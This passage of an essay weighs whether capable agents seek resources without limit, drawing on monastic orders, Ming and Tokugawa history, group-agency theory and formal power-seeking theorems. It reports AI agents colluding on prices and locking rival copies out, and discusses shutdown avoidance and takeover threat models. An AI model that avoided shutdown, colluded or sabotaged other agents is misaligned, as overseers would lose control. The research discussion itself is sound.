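The vow still made some difference. When Henry VIII's agents closed the English friaries in 1538, they found that most had little land beyond their own gardens, and many were in debt. The Franciscans had acquired far more than Francis wanted but far less than the Cistercians, who had never promised that their order would be poor.

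### Land and loans in China

Buddhist monks in China also gave up personal wealth, but their monasteries became rich. *Buddhism in Chinese society*, a classic study by the French historian Gernet, describes the fifth to tenth centuries, when monastic estates controlled a sizeable share of the economy. Overmyer (1995), in a review of the English translation, lists land, serfs, mills, oil presses and pawnshops among their property, and adds that monasteries served as inns and hospitals. He points out that Gernet relied mostly on officials and scholars outside Buddhism and stayed close to their critical view. These officials and scholars had reason to emphasize the monks' wealth.

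Emperors and wealthy families gave monasteries land to earn religious merit. Some families also put their estates in a monastery's name to avoid tax. Monks generally did not pay tax or do compulsory labour for the state, so the government could lose income whenever a man became a monk or a monastery received land.

Lending grew out of religious rules. Monastic codes translated from Indian languages allowed a community to lend out a permanent gift and spend only the interest, on repairs or lamps, so that the gift would last forever. The Chinese called such a fund an "inexhaustible treasury". The monastery could profit from the loans, though individual monks could not. At Dunhuang, an oasis town in the far northwest, monasteries lent grain in spring and commonly charged 50% interest at harvest. At that rate, a monastery that lent out 10 sacks and then lent everything it got back each spring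 would have 76 sacks after five years, but bad harvests and ruined borrowers kept actual growth far below that. These accounts survived in a sealed cave at Dunhuang, which may not have been typical of the whole country.

In the early 840s Emperor Wuzong, a Daoist whose treasury was short of money, began forcing monks and nuns out of religious life. In his edict of 845 he complained that when one man does not farm, someone else goes hungry. He reported that his officials had destroyed more than 4,600 monasteries and 40,000 smaller shrines, put 260,500 monks and nuns back on the tax rolls, and taken 150,000 slaves from the monasteries. The officials also melted down bronze statues and bells to make coins.

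The edict also says they seized several tens of millions of *qing* of good land, which can't be right. A qing was a little over 5 hectares, so even 30 million qing would be about 160 million hectares, more farmland than China has today. A copyist may have made a mistake, or the court may have exaggerated. The count of monks and nuns is more believable, because officials needed it to collect taxes.

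Emperor Wuzong's suppression never reached Dunhuang because the town was under Tibetan rule. Elsewhere, monasteries lost in a few years what they had taken centuries to acquire, because they had no army to defend their land and grain. After Wuzong died in 846, his successor let many monasteries reopen.

### The English dissolution

English kings tried to limit monastic land long before they seized it. A statute of 1279 forbade people to give land to the Church without permission, because such gifts deprived lords of income. A lord could collect payments when a landholder died, married or left an heir under age, and a monastery never did any of these. The king sold exemptions, so the law slowed the growth of monastic estates but did not stop it.

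By the 1530s England had more than 800 religious houses. A royal survey of 1535 put the monasteries' net income at roughly £136,000 a year, more than the king's ordinary revenue. Estimates of their share of the country's land range from about a sixth to a third, though some of the higher estimates seem to include the estates of bishops and parish churches. Parliament closed the smaller houses in 1536, and the last large one surrendered in 1540.

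The king took the plate and jewels, and his officials auctioned off most of the other goods. Andersen and colleagues report that the land was often sold to its existing tenants. Monks who cooperated usually received pensions, and those who resisted got nothing or stood trial for treason. Few Cistercians had asked to leave religious life when officials offered them the chance, so many of them probably still believed in it, however rich their houses had become.

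Both seizures give little support to the selection claim. Wealth helped monasteries found new houses and outlast poorer landowners, but it also gave a government short of money a reason to close them. Poverty didn't protect the friars either, since Henry VIII closed their houses too.

### The Carthusian limits

The Carthusians came closest to deciding how much was enough and keeping to it. They began in 1084, when Bruno of Cologne and six companions settled in the Chartreuse, a high valley in the French Alps. They lived as hermits in separate cells around a cloister and met mainly for some of the services. Guigo, the fifth prior, wrote down their customs in about 1127, and Ginex has translated them.

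Guigo's rules barred the monks from the sources of income that had made other monasteries rich. To remove "every occasion of greed", he forbade them to possess anything outside their valley, including fields, vineyards, churches and tithes. He would not bury outsiders in their cemetery or promise yearly masses for the dead, for which donors elsewhere paid well. If a relative sent a monk a present, the prior gave it to somebody else. Lay brothers did not own even their walking sticks.

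Guigo also limited the house to 13 monks, with a fourteenth only if he was exceptionally promising and the house could afford him. The limit for lay brothers was 16, though the house already had more because some had grown too old to work. Peter the Venerable, the abbot who had found 300 monks at Cluny and food for fewer than 100, admired the Carthusians. According to New Advent's summary of his description, they restricted their land and cattle, and had 13 monks, 18 lay brothers and a few servants.

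Guigo based the limits on how many people the valley could support by farming and raising animals, without counting on gifts. A larger community would have had to beg or wander, which he thought would ruin a life of solitude. He advised his successors to reduce the number if the land ever failed to feed even 13 monks. The Carthusians made their goal satiable by fixing the number of people and how simply they would live, which together fixed how much they needed. Most groups with a fixed income instead take in people until it runs short and then look for more income.

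The limit on monks lasted well. England eventually had nine Carthusian houses, and six of them still had places for only 13 monks. Two had places for 25, and one for 30, because richer founders paid for more cells. All nine together had room for 158 monks, about half the number Peter had found at Cluny. One of the larger houses kept its numbers low even at the edge of London, where gifts were easy to come by, so the valley's poor soil can't explain the limit.

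The limits on wealth were weaker. In the early twelfth century, when some men opened iron mines on a pasture of the Grande Chartreuse, the order's first house, the monks expelled them and filled in the pits. They refused to allow mining even for gold. But Mélo, in *Les chartreux et la sidérurgie aux XIIe et XIIIe siècles*, describes 23 heaps of iron slag near the Carthusian house of Pomier, in Savoy, from between about 1160 and 1225. The heaps total some 4,000 cubic metres, and all are on the monks' land. No document shows that the monks made the iron, so the link depends on the dates and the location. Written records show that from 1182 the Grande Chartreuse was obtaining exemptions from tolls and trade taxes, and that by 1196 Carthusians were buying and selling at Lyon.

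Mélo finds that the order's statutes of 1259 kept Guigo's basic principles, including strict limits on the number of people and livestock. It is unclear how long the livestock limit survived in practice. The rule about land had broken down by the seventeenth century at the latest, when the Grande Chartreuse bought farms and whole lordships beyond its original bounds. The larger estate cost more to run, and in 1676 a fire destroyed the monastery. Innocent Le Masson, who led the order from that year, paid these costs by selling timber from thousands of hectares of forest and expanding the monks' ironworks. The abbot of a stricter order complained that the new buildings were too grand.

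Inspection mostly kept the other limits in place. The priors of all the houses met in a general chapter from 1141, and every year from 1155. In 1217 the order added regular visits to each house, according to *Provincia di «Lombardia propinquior» e «Ordo Cartusiensis» nel XV secolo*, an essay on its houses in northern Italy. The chapter's surviving records include general orders and reprimands. Hogg used these records in *Daily Life in the Charterhouses of Lethenkow and Lechnitz* to study two houses in what is now Slovakia. A prior who wanted more monks or more land had to answer to men from other houses who would gain nothing from either. The Cistercians also had a general chapter and visits, however, so inspection alone can't explain the difference. Guigo had also limited the number of monks, which inspectors could check more easily than whether an abbey had become too rich.

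The limits applied to each Carthusian house but not to the order, which grew by adding small houses, as the Amish added small farms. It had two houses in 1109, 11 in 1136, 34 in 1178 and nearly 200 by the early sixteenth century. But it spread slowly compared with the Cistercians, who founded more than 300 houses in their first 60 years. England gained only two more Carthusian houses in the two centuries after its first one opened.

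The Carthusians are a partial exception to the claim that nearly any goal leads to gathering resources without limit, because many of their houses could have taken in more monks and chose not to for centuries. They are weaker evidence against a lasting tendency to acquire things. Guigo expected greed and wrote rules to prevent it, and where those rules failed, the monks bought land as other landlords did.

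Carthusian monks now also limit their production of Chartreuse, a herbal liqueur they have made since the eighteenth century. Its sales help to support the order. In 2023, when demand was rising and shops were running out, the company that sells it told customers that the monks had decided not to increase production, to protect their time for solitude and prayer.

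## Who stopped: the society, its rulers or its members?

The claim that most capable agents will seek more resources applies to a society only if the society is an agent. A Carthusian monk owned nothing and his house kept to 13 monks, but his order went on founding houses, so whether "the Carthusians" stopped growing depends on whether the name means the monk, the house or the order. Similarly, the sentence "Ming China stopped sending fleets" describes some 65 million people as one agent with one set of wants.

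### What makes a group an agent

In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the philosopher Christian List sets three conditions for being an agent, building on his earlier work with Philip Pettit. An agent has representations of how things are, which serve as its beliefs, and of how it would like them to be, which serve as its goals, and it can act on those beliefs to pursue those goals. Someone who wants tea, believes there is some in the kitchen and goes to get it meets all three conditions. List thinks that well-organized companies, courts, churches and states do too, but that the pedestrians in a street do not. Workers on strike may not either, because people can act together without forming a new agent.

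List argues that group agency is more than a figure of speech because social scientists need it to explain what happens. Economists model a firm as trying to maximize profit, and students of the Cold War model the United States and the Soviet Union as two players in a game. If we can't explain a group's behavior without attributing goals to it, we have a provisional reason to think it has them. But a useful description may still be false, and List treats the success of such explanations only as evidence that a group is an agent.

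The Ming court passes fairly easily, because it received reports from its frontiers, wanted silver and horses, and sent armies to get them. The shogunate, a Cistercian abbey and an Amish district, where members vote on the rules, also pass. The Amish as a whole probably don't, since no body forms judgments or acts for all of them.

### Three consistent voters, one inconsistent council

A group can have incoherent beliefs even when each member's beliefs are coherent. Suppose three councillors vote on whether to end an expensive series of voyages.

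| | Is the treasury short? | If it is short, should the voyages end? | Should the voyages end? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Councillor A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Councillor B | Yes | No | No |
| Councillor C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each councillor's answers are consistent, but the majority's are not, because the council has decided that the treasury is short, that a shortage means the voyages should end, and that the voyages should not end. According to *Paradoxes*, an introduction to the problem on a London School of Economics website, this can happen whenever the questions include three or more statements that cannot all be true together but could be if any one of them were removed.

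The council could avoid the contradiction by voting only on the first two questions and accepting what follows. It would then end the voyages, although two of the three councillors want them to continue. A council can even end voyages that all its members would have continued. Suppose the rule is to end the voyages if the treasury is short, the frontier is in danger and the harvest has failed, and otherwise to continue. If each councillor doubts a different one of these conditions, each condition passes by two votes to one, and the voyages end. List notes that in extreme cases a group can hold a view that none of its members shares. A group can therefore be a genuine agent and decide to halt, but its decision may not show what any of its members wanted.

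Goals have the same problem as beliefs. Suppose three council members rank what to spend money on. A's order is fleet, army, canals; B's is army, canals, fleet; and C's is canals, fleet, army. Majorities then prefer the fleet to the army, the army to canals, and canals to the fleet, so the council's preferences are circular, like those of Omohundro's traveller. No voting rule entirely avoids such trouble. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* explains, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining people's preferences over three or more options satisfies five plausible-looking conditions, one of which is that there be no dictator. An emperor who decides everything gives his state consistent goals, but they are his own and may be abandoned when he dies.

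How well a country can be treated as a single agent also depends on how it makes decisions. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, simulated five countries with a total of 1,000 citizens, who voted on how much their country should pollute. They changed what the citizens wanted, as a tax might, and tried to predict the new pollution levels by treating each country as one agent. When countries used the median vote, the prediction error was 88.6 per cent smaller than that of a forecast that ignored the change. It was 95 per cent smaller under a rule that charges voters for the costs their votes impose on others. But when a randomly chosen citizen decided for the whole country, the prediction was 9.3 per cent worse than the simple forecast, partly because no model can predict a random draw.

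Ming policy on the voyages resembled that last rule in that it was reversed each time the throne changed hands. Emperors were not chosen by lot, and each ruler's choices make sense on their own. But an observer who assumed that China had one steady view of the voyages would have been wrong about every second reign.

### Contentment, deadlock and private gain

A group may stop expanding because it has what it wants, as the Carthusians' founding house did once its valley could support its few monks. Such cases are the clearest evidence on whether goals lead to gathering resources, because the group's own goal explains why it stopped.

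Deadlock can also stop a society from expanding, even when everyone in it wants more. Ming officials and eunuchs both wanted control of the treasury, and the voyages ended when the officials became more powerful. Neither side had decided that it had enough. If each faction counts as an agent, their quarrel supports the pursuit claim, since each was trying to get resources that the other held.

Rulers may also stop a group from expanding because they benefit, as the shogunate did when it kept foreign trade from rival lords. The merchants who could no longer sail abroad had not chosen to stop.

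The circumstances in which a group resumes expanding can help show whether it stopped because it was content, because its factions were deadlocked, or because its rulers benefited. A contented group should gather more after a loss and stop once it has replaced what it lost. A deadlocked group should resume when one faction wins or an opponent leaves, as the Ming court did after the death of the finance minister who opposed the voyages. A halt that benefits rulers should end when their interests change. Japan's shogunate, for example, let the lords buy and build modern weapons once foreign warships threatened it more than the lords did.

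Some cases fit none of these descriptions. The Ming left Vietnam because they were losing. Amish districts refuse cars because they fear what cars would do to their children. That refusal is evidence about their goals, but it doesn't show that they have all they want.

### Restraint and acquisition at four levels

The table below sorts each society's actions by who took them. "Organisation" means a body within the society, such as a ministry, a lord's domain, a farm or an abbey. For the monks, the order counts as the whole population.

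| | Individual | Organisation | Ruling group | Whole population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ming China | Acquisition: merchants smuggled and farmers cleared land | Acquisition: ministries took over the eunuchs' storehouses | Both: ended the voyages but conquered land in the southwest | Acquisition: numbers and farmland grew |
| Tokugawa Japan | Both: villagers cleared land, and later many had fewer children | Acquisition: Satsuma controlled Ryukyu and Matsumae spread into Ezo | Both: gave up overseas shipping but guarded its power over the lords | Both: rapid growth, then little after 1721 |
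| Amish | Restraint: no cars or public electricity | Restraint: most farms and firms stay small | Restraint: bishops uphold the limits and no central body exists | Acquisition: numbers double about every 20 years |
| Monastic orders | Restraint: monks own nothing | Both: Cistercian abbeys bought land, while many Carthusian houses stayed small | Restraint: yearly chapters set limits, though some failed | Acquisition: orders founded more houses |

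No row in the table shows restraint at every level. Every ruling group held back from something, and every population grew for at least part of the period. One reason is that rulers can make a rule and punish people who break it, while a population has no way to decide anything as a group. Restraint at one level can also lead to acquisition at another, as when frugal monks made their abbeys rich, or when Amish families keep their farms small and the next generation looks for land in new counties.

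The last column supports the pursuit claim less strongly than it appears to. Nobody planned the growth of the Amish, so their growth is mainly evidence about the selection claim. The new houses of a monastic order are better evidence of pursuit, because abbots discussed them at meetings and sent monks to found them.

Having several levels to choose from also makes it easy to defend or reject the pursuit claim whatever the evidence, because almost every society contains someone who gathered resources and someone who refused them. A fair test therefore has to name the agent before looking at what it did. By that standard, the single Carthusian house is the best candidate for a contented agent, far better than Ming China or Tokugawa Japan.

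### The conquerors were divided too

If quarrels and self-serving rulers disqualify these halts as evidence, they should also disqualify famous cases of expansion. The colonial empires were no more united than the Ming court, yet their conquests are an obvious example for anyone who thinks that capable agents gather whatever they can reach.

In 1784 the British Parliament declared that schemes of conquest in India were contrary to the nation's wishes, honour and policy, but the East India Company went on conquering. Between 1798 and 1805 its governor-general, Richard Wellesley, seized large territories while the company's directors in London complained about the cost. Officers in India could win plunder and promotion from a war that left the company in debt. It would be inconsistent to treat these conquests as proof of what Britain wanted while dismissing the end of the Ming voyages as a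 palace quarrel.

Conquest at least requires somebody to want it, whereas a halt can come about without anyone wanting it, for example because two factions fail to agree. This makes expansion better evidence that *some* agent was seeking resources, but it is weak evidence about most agents, because a society contains many groups and only one has to start a war. Suppose 20 groups could each launch an expedition, and each independently has a 10 per cent chance of wanting to. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9<sup>20</sup>, or about 88 per cent. An observer would probably see an expanding society even though each group was very likely to be content.

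Where several groups must all agree, the opposite error occurs. If an expedition needs the consent of four bodies, and each independently has an 80 per cent chance of favouring it, all four will agree only about 41 per cent of the time (0.8<sup>4</sup>). The society will usually stay at home even though each body was likely to favour going. Real groups influence one another, so these figures are only illustrative, but the same wants can produce an expanding society or a stationary one, depending on who can act alone and who can veto.

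Some evidence from large groups is still usable. List allows for deep disagreements and power struggles inside a group agent, as long as we still need the group's goals to explain what it does. The Ming state meets that standard in its wars against Luchuan, which make little sense unless the state wanted submission and tribute. So historical cases of expanding and of stopping can both count, provided we apply the same standard whether a fleet sailed or stayed in port.

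### Groups of AI agents

The instrumental convergence argument usually concerns one machine with one goal, but developers increasingly run many AI agents together. *Towards a Science of Collective AI* (2026) describes systems in which a central planner manages the other agents, systems in which group behavior emerges from interactions among equal agents, and hybrids of the two. List thinks such systems and human societies are more alike than one might expect. He suggests that a company or a state is already a kind of artificial intelligence that runs on people instead of electronics.

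In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) expect that groups of advanced AI agents could become agents in their own right, for instance as fully automated corporations. Some groups might coordinate through prices and auctions, as a market does, while others might consist of copies of one system under central direction. Human organisations need layers of managers partly because people can exchange only so much information, whereas an AI chief executive might talk to every employee directly. Factions would have fewer places to form in a group like that than they did in the Ming bureaucracy.

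Experiments suggest that copies of a model behave alike but are not always united. The AI company Anthropic reports in *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) that when 30 agents running on the same model began building a game together, 18 gave their separate versions of the code the same name. In a simulated market, agents told to maximize their own profits soon agreed on minimum prices, and they matched prices even without a private channel. But when agents shared a computer system with limited capacity, they flooded it with requests. In one run, they all made the same choice and got almost nothing done as a group, because the system accepted 117 of their 2.4 million requests.

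Copies of a model that are given different goals can come into conflict despite their shared origin, as Yongle's officials and eunuchs did. Anthropic told three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about one another. They soon took each other for saboteurs and began to interfere with each other's work. Some runs ended when one agent locked the others out, some when the others gave up, and some in a truce. With the company's Mythos 5 model, 98 per cent of 120 runs ended in a truce, while most runs with two older models ended by force or never settled.

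Even one AI may be less unified than the usual argument assumes. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of a model's error was random variation between attempts rather than a consistent bias. The random share grew as the tested models spent longer reasoning and acting. This is evidence about how models fail, though, and a model that fails erratically may still pursue its goal steadily when it succeeds.

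Training may make groups of AI agents more cohesive. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) predicts that developers will train agents to work together instead of relying mainly on written instructions to coordinate them. People can also train together, as monks and soldiers do, but they keep their own bodies, families and ambitions. Copies of an AI need not have any of these, so a group of them with the same instructions could be closer to a single agent than any society has been.

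The parts of a system also don't need to share its goal. Jørgensen and colleagues analyse a common machine learning design with two components, an actor and a critic. The critic tries to predict how much reward each action will bring, and the actor chooses the action the critic rates most highly. Neither component is directly trying to get the reward, but the researchers prove that, in a simple one-step version, the pair behaves as one agent that is. A group of AI agents could seek resources that none of its members wanted, much as the three councillors could end voyages that all of them would have continued.

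## Does the formal theory predict that some agents will stop?

Quarrels within a group can hide what its members want. The formal theory of instrumental convergence avoids this difficulty because it describes an imaginary agent with one consistent set of goals, which always picks the best means to them. Even this agent may stop gathering resources, depending on how much the next unit would help and what the agent would have to give up to get it.

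### What the next unit is worth

Suppose an agent values *R* units of some resource at 100(1 − e<sup>−*R*/10</sup>). The value rises from zero towards 100 but never reaches it. Ten units are worth about 63, twenty about 86 and fifty about 99.3. The slope of this curve, 10e<sup>−*R*/10</sup>, is the value per unit of a small additional amount. If gathering each unit loses the agent *c* on the same scale, it should keep gathering until the slope falls to *c*. It stops at about 23 units when *c* is 1 and at about 69 when *c* is 0.01, so dividing *c* by 100 only triples the amount it gathers. It would gather 1,000 units only if *c* fell to about 4 × 10<sup>−43</sup>.

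This agent has a satiable goal, since extra resources soon add almost nothing. Another agent might value every unit of resources equally. If each unit adds 2 in value and gathering it takes away 1, the agent gains as much from the thousandth unit as from the first, so it never stops gathering. If gathering each unit takes away 3, every unit is a net loss and the agent gathers none.

Many goals probably lie between these extremes. Suppose *R* units are worth 10 ln(1 + *R*), so that each unit adds less value than the one before but the total can grow without limit. The table shows where each agent stops.

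| Cost of one unit | Value with a ceiling | Value that slows but has no ceiling | Straight line, 2 per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12 units | 2.3 units | Gathers nothing |
| 1 | 23 units | 9 units | Never stops |
| 0.1 | 46 units | 99 units | Never stops |
| 0.01 | 69 units | 999 units | Never stops |

When resources are hard to get, the agent in the third column stops before the agent with a ceiling. It wants more than that agent does, but this shows only when resources become easy to get. The Ming court had to crew and provision a fleet for every voyage, so resources from overseas were hard for it to get. A government that stopped under those conditions might have had all it wanted, or it might have wanted far more but found the next unit too hard to get. An observer could tell which was true only by seeing what the government did when resources became easier to get.

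The price of each unit may also change as the agent grows. If the *R*th unit costs *R*/50, even the straight-line agent stops at 100 units, much as a conqueror might stop when each new province lies farther from his capital. But if the price of each unit falls as fast as its value, even the agent with a ceiling never stops. Bostrom's self-copying space probes would put a singleton, an agent with no serious rivals, in roughly this position.

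### Thirty-two paperclips

Bostrom argued that a goal can look finite and still have no natural end. His example is an agent that wants only to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can't be completely sure that it counted correctly or that each one meets the specification, and more resources would let it check again. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading guide to a chapter of Bostrom's later book, gives a version with ten paperclips, in which the agent always gains more by becoming more certain than by stopping.

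The example works only if acquiring resources has no downside for the agent, or one too small to ever outweigh the doubt. Suppose success is worth 100 and the agent thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that it has failed. Each check, with repairs if necessary, cuts that chance to a tenth of what it was. The first check is then worth 0.09, the second 0.009 and the third 0.0009. The agent never has a reason to stop if checks have no downside, but it stops after two if each check also takes away 0.001 of value.

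Sometimes gathering resources would get in the way of the goal itself. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow imagines an agent that wants only to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible. Gathering resources on the way would delay it. For an agent with a second goal, every check also takes time that it could have spent on that goal. And doubt leads to acquisition only where more resources would help to settle it. Buying a vineyard, for example, would not have helped a Carthusian who wondered whether he was living in true solitude.

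Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that Bostrom's reasoning needs an account of what it is to promote a goal. In the paperclip example, the tenth check would raise the chance of success by less than one in a trillion, and it is not obvious that such a small gain gives an agent any reason to act.

### Resources for nothing

The case for gathering resources is much stronger if doing so uses none, or soon returns at least as much as it uses. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) describe an agent in a universe made up of separate regions. At each step the agent divides its resources among the regions and acts in each one, and more resources make more actions possible. The agent cares only about the final state of the universe, and it may not care about some regions at all.

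In the formal theory, a "cheap lunch" is a plan for one region that uses some resources temporarily and ends with more than it started with. Building solar panels is an example, because they eventually produce more energy than it took to make them. Suppose the agent's best plan leaves a region alone, the agent doesn't care what happens there, and it has enough idle resources for a cheap lunch. Then adding the cheap lunch never makes the plan worse, and it makes the plan better if the agent can use the extra resources somewhere it does care about.

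Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that such an agent will take resources unless its goals give it a specific reason not to. It will trade with others only while trade brings in more resources than force would. It will leave people alone only if it values the state of the region they live in, and perhaps not even then.

Japan's expansion into Ezo fits the model, because the fisheries there were poorly defended and fairly easy to take. The model fits the friars badly, because it assumes that resources never do harm, whereas property defeated one of the friars' main purposes. The model's agent also cares only about the final outcome, so the model can't represent someone who objects to how they have to live in the meantime.

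### Counting the goals that favour more options

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, asked whether most goals favour keeping options open. Most later theorems about power-seeking build on theirs. The researchers used a Markov decision process, a simplified world in which an agent moves between a limited number of states and receives a numerical reward in each. A reward function sets the reward for every state and so represents a goal.

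Suppose an agent can turn left into room A, where it must stay forever, or turn right into a hallway and then settle in room B or room C. It cares only about the room where it ends up. The rooms have rewards of 3, 2 and 1, but we don't know which room has which, so the agent could have any of six goals. Turning right is best for four of them, because B or C has the highest reward, and turning left is best for the other two.

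The proof works by swapping rewards. If an assignment makes A the best room, exchanging the rewards of A and B makes turning right best. This pairs each assignment that favours left with a different one that favours right, so at least as many favour right as left. The assignments that make C the best room also favour right and belong to no pair, so more assignments favour right than left.

The general theorem replaces rooms with patterns of future visits to states. Let *F*(*s*) be all the patterns an agent can bring about from state *s*. If *F*(*s*) contains a copy of *F*(*s*′) once some states have exchanged labels, then

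POWER(*s*) ≥<sub>most</sub> POWER(*s*′).

The symbol ≥<sub>most</sub> means that, whatever rewards we start with, at least as many ways of shuffling them among the states rank *s* above *s*′ as the reverse. Turner and colleagues define power as

POWER(*s*, *γ*) = ((1 − *γ*)/*γ*) × E[*V*\*(*s*, *γ*) − *R*(*s*)].

Here *V*\* is the total reward from the best plan starting at *s*, *R*(*s*) is the reward for already being there, and E is the average over the goals the agent might have. The discount rate *γ* is between 0 and 1, and is higher for an agent that cares more about the distant future. The fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit as *γ* approaches 1. If every reward is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, a dead end like room A has a power of 1/2, which is the average reward. The hallway has a power of 2/3, which is the average of the higher of two rewards.

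The model usually represents being shut down as a dead end, so most reward functions favour avoiding it. In *Pac-Man*, for example, most reward functions favour staying away from the ghosts, even if those functions are unrelated to the game's usual score.

None of this implies that the agent will keep adding options. By the same measure, a choice of *n* rooms has a power of *n*/(*n* + 1). The second room adds 1/6, but the hundredth adds only about 1/10,000. Turner and colleagues include no penalty for adding rooms, but with a penalty of 0.001 per room, an agent should stop at 31.

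The agent also keeps B and C open only until it has to choose, and then it settles in one of them. Gallow describes a game in which, each day, an agent may take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next day's. If there are ten prizes and we have no idea which one the agent likes best, there is a 90 per cent chance that it waits on the first day, but it eventually takes a prize and stops.

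Turner and colleagues also show that a step towards more power can be a mistake for most goals. In their example, one path leads to a place from which the agent can eventually reach any of three final states, and the other leads more directly to a place from which it can reach only two of them. The first place has a power of 3/4 and the second 2/3, but the direct path is better for two-thirds of goals because the path to more power is a detour.

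The theorems in "Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" are about agents that always find the best plan in a finite world they can fully observe. The paper cautions that real systems seldom meet these conditions, and it only conjectures that agents who care about the distant future will gather resources at others' expense.

### From counting goals to predicting behaviour

Thorstad makes three objections to using this theorem as evidence that AI will disempower humanity. The first is that the theorem supports the wrong premise. If most goals favour avoiding shutdown, a machine that already aims to take over would be hard to stop, but it doesn't follow that many machines would aim to take over. Power in the theorem only means being well placed to achieve one's goals, which might be to help humanity or to save the whales.

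His second objection is about how the theorem counts outcomes. Suppose designers replace the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can move around in but never leave. There it only does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going in. For example, if there are 10 final states outside Dreamland and 990 inside, and no two have the same reward, the best state is in Dreamland for 99 per cent of the ways to assign the rewards.

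Defenders of the theorem could accept this result, but then the danger would be easy to remedy. Or they could reply that an intelligent agent would notice that the dreams are much alike. Thorstad has some sympathy with that reply, but defenders who make it abandon the counting argument, because they admit that the number of states is a poor guide to what an agent will do.

The same problem arises with historical choices, because the theorem provides no way to decide which outcomes to count. If staying in Japan counts as one outcome and each foreign port counts as another, most goals favour going abroad. But most goals favour staying if we also count each farm, marriage and poem that a person might have at home as a separate outcome.

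Thorstad's third objection is that an agent acts on the goals it has, not on shuffled versions of them. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but the fact that they could be swapped doesn't make him likely to rob her. If we add blackmail and murder to his options, more of the shuffled goals favour crime, but he is no more dangerous.

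This objection is strong whenever we know something about where an agent's goals came from. Turner and colleagues partly accept it, noting that designers try to choose good rewards and that some assignments may be more likely than others. Their count is a reasonable guide only when we have no such information, and historians usually have some. For example, Guigo, the early Carthusian prior, wrote rules to protect solitude, so we know he valued it.

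### An agent with random desires

Gallow grants that we know nothing about the agent's desires and still finds little support for the usual list of convergent goals. He imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, and chooses at random how much she values each way the world might turn out. These values are independent of one another, have the same average, and are as likely to fall a given distance above it as below it. Sia is then equally likely to prefer either of any two actions, such as seizing a silver mine and leaving it alone.

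Gallow finds three biases in more complicated choices. Sia is more likely to choose actions that leave less to chance, because the value of a gamble is an average over several worlds and so is less likely than the value of a sure thing to be the highest. She tends to prefer choices that lead to further choices, as in the game with the prizes. And in many simple cases she is more likely to keep her present desires than to change them. He finds no general bias towards survival, resources, technology or better thinking.

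His Russian roulette example shows that a bias towards further choices differs from a wish to survive. Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or point a revolver with one bullet in its six chambers at herself and fire. If she lives, she gets the same choice again. If her desires are random, then other things being equal she is more likely to fire, because the safe option leads to no more choices.

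These biases may also be small. People asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they are unlikely to say either. Gallow proves that in a single decision among three actions, Sia has at least a 25 per cent chance of choosing each one. If one of the three is to stop expanding, she has at least that chance of stopping.

In an online discussion, Gallow said that anyone objecting to his argument should object to how he spreads probability over desires. He assumes that Sia's values for different worlds are independent, which is hard to accept. An agent that values a world with a million paperclips would probably value one with a million and one almost equally. Agents with real goals tend to value similar worlds similarly, so something that helps bring about one good world often helps bring about others. Gallow's coin toss therefore probably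 understates how useful resources are.

His argument is stronger when he lets Sia care about what she does as well as what results. In the example with three rooms, the agent in room B doesn't mind how it got there. But the Franciscans cared how they came to eat their bread. The bread was the same whether they or the pope owned it, but to them eating bread they owned was a different and worse outcome, so ownership gave them no new way to reach the outcome they wanted.

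### Easy to please and hard to please

Tarsney defends more of the original thesis. He measures an agent's power by the lotteries it can bring about, where a lottery lists the chance of each possible outcome. He assumes that the agent's goals are random in the broad sense that no outcome is more likely than another to be the one it likes, no pattern of preferences is ruled out in advance, and it prefers some outcomes to others.

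If one position offers every lottery that another does and some extra ones, an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose it, though the agent may not want any of the extras. If the larger set extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it. Money and energy come close to extending the set in every direction, because they raise the chance of success at almost anything. Survival usually adds lotteries too, since a dead agent has only one left, and a living agent could generally get the same one by doing nothing.

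Most real choices don't fit this pattern, because they open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of such choices by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will do. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. An agent can either rule out one of them and leave the other nine equally likely, or make one outcome three times as likely as each of the others.

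An easy-to-please agent values nine of ten outcomes at 1 (perfect) and the other at 0 (worthless), while a hard-to-please agent values one outcome at 1 and the other nine at 0. The table shows what each can expect.

| | Rule out one outcome | Make one outcome three times as likely |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please | 1 | 0.92 |
| Hard to please | 0.11 | 0.25 |

The easy-to-please agent wants protection from the one disaster, while the hard-to-please agent wants a better chance of the one success. No single ranking of the two options by how much power they give would predict both agents' choices.

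The Tokugawa shoguns seem to have been fairly easy to satisfy. They could accept many futures for Japan as long as no lord overthrew them, so they put their effort into weakening the lords. The Yongle Emperor of China was harder to satisfy because he wanted kings as far away as Arabia to acknowledge him, so he sent out fleets. An observer who knew only that both the shoguns and Yongle wanted power could not have predicted that they would act differently.

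Tarsney's results also leave open how much risk an agent will take to gain power. Suppose its present position is worth 0.8, a stronger one would be worth 0.9, and failing in the attempt would be worth 0. It should accept up to an 11 per cent chance of failure. If the two positions are worth 0.98 and 0.99, it should accept only about 1 per cent. An agent that already has most of what it wants will therefore turn down risks that an agent with less would take, even though both would accept more power if there were no risk.

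### When absolute power is available

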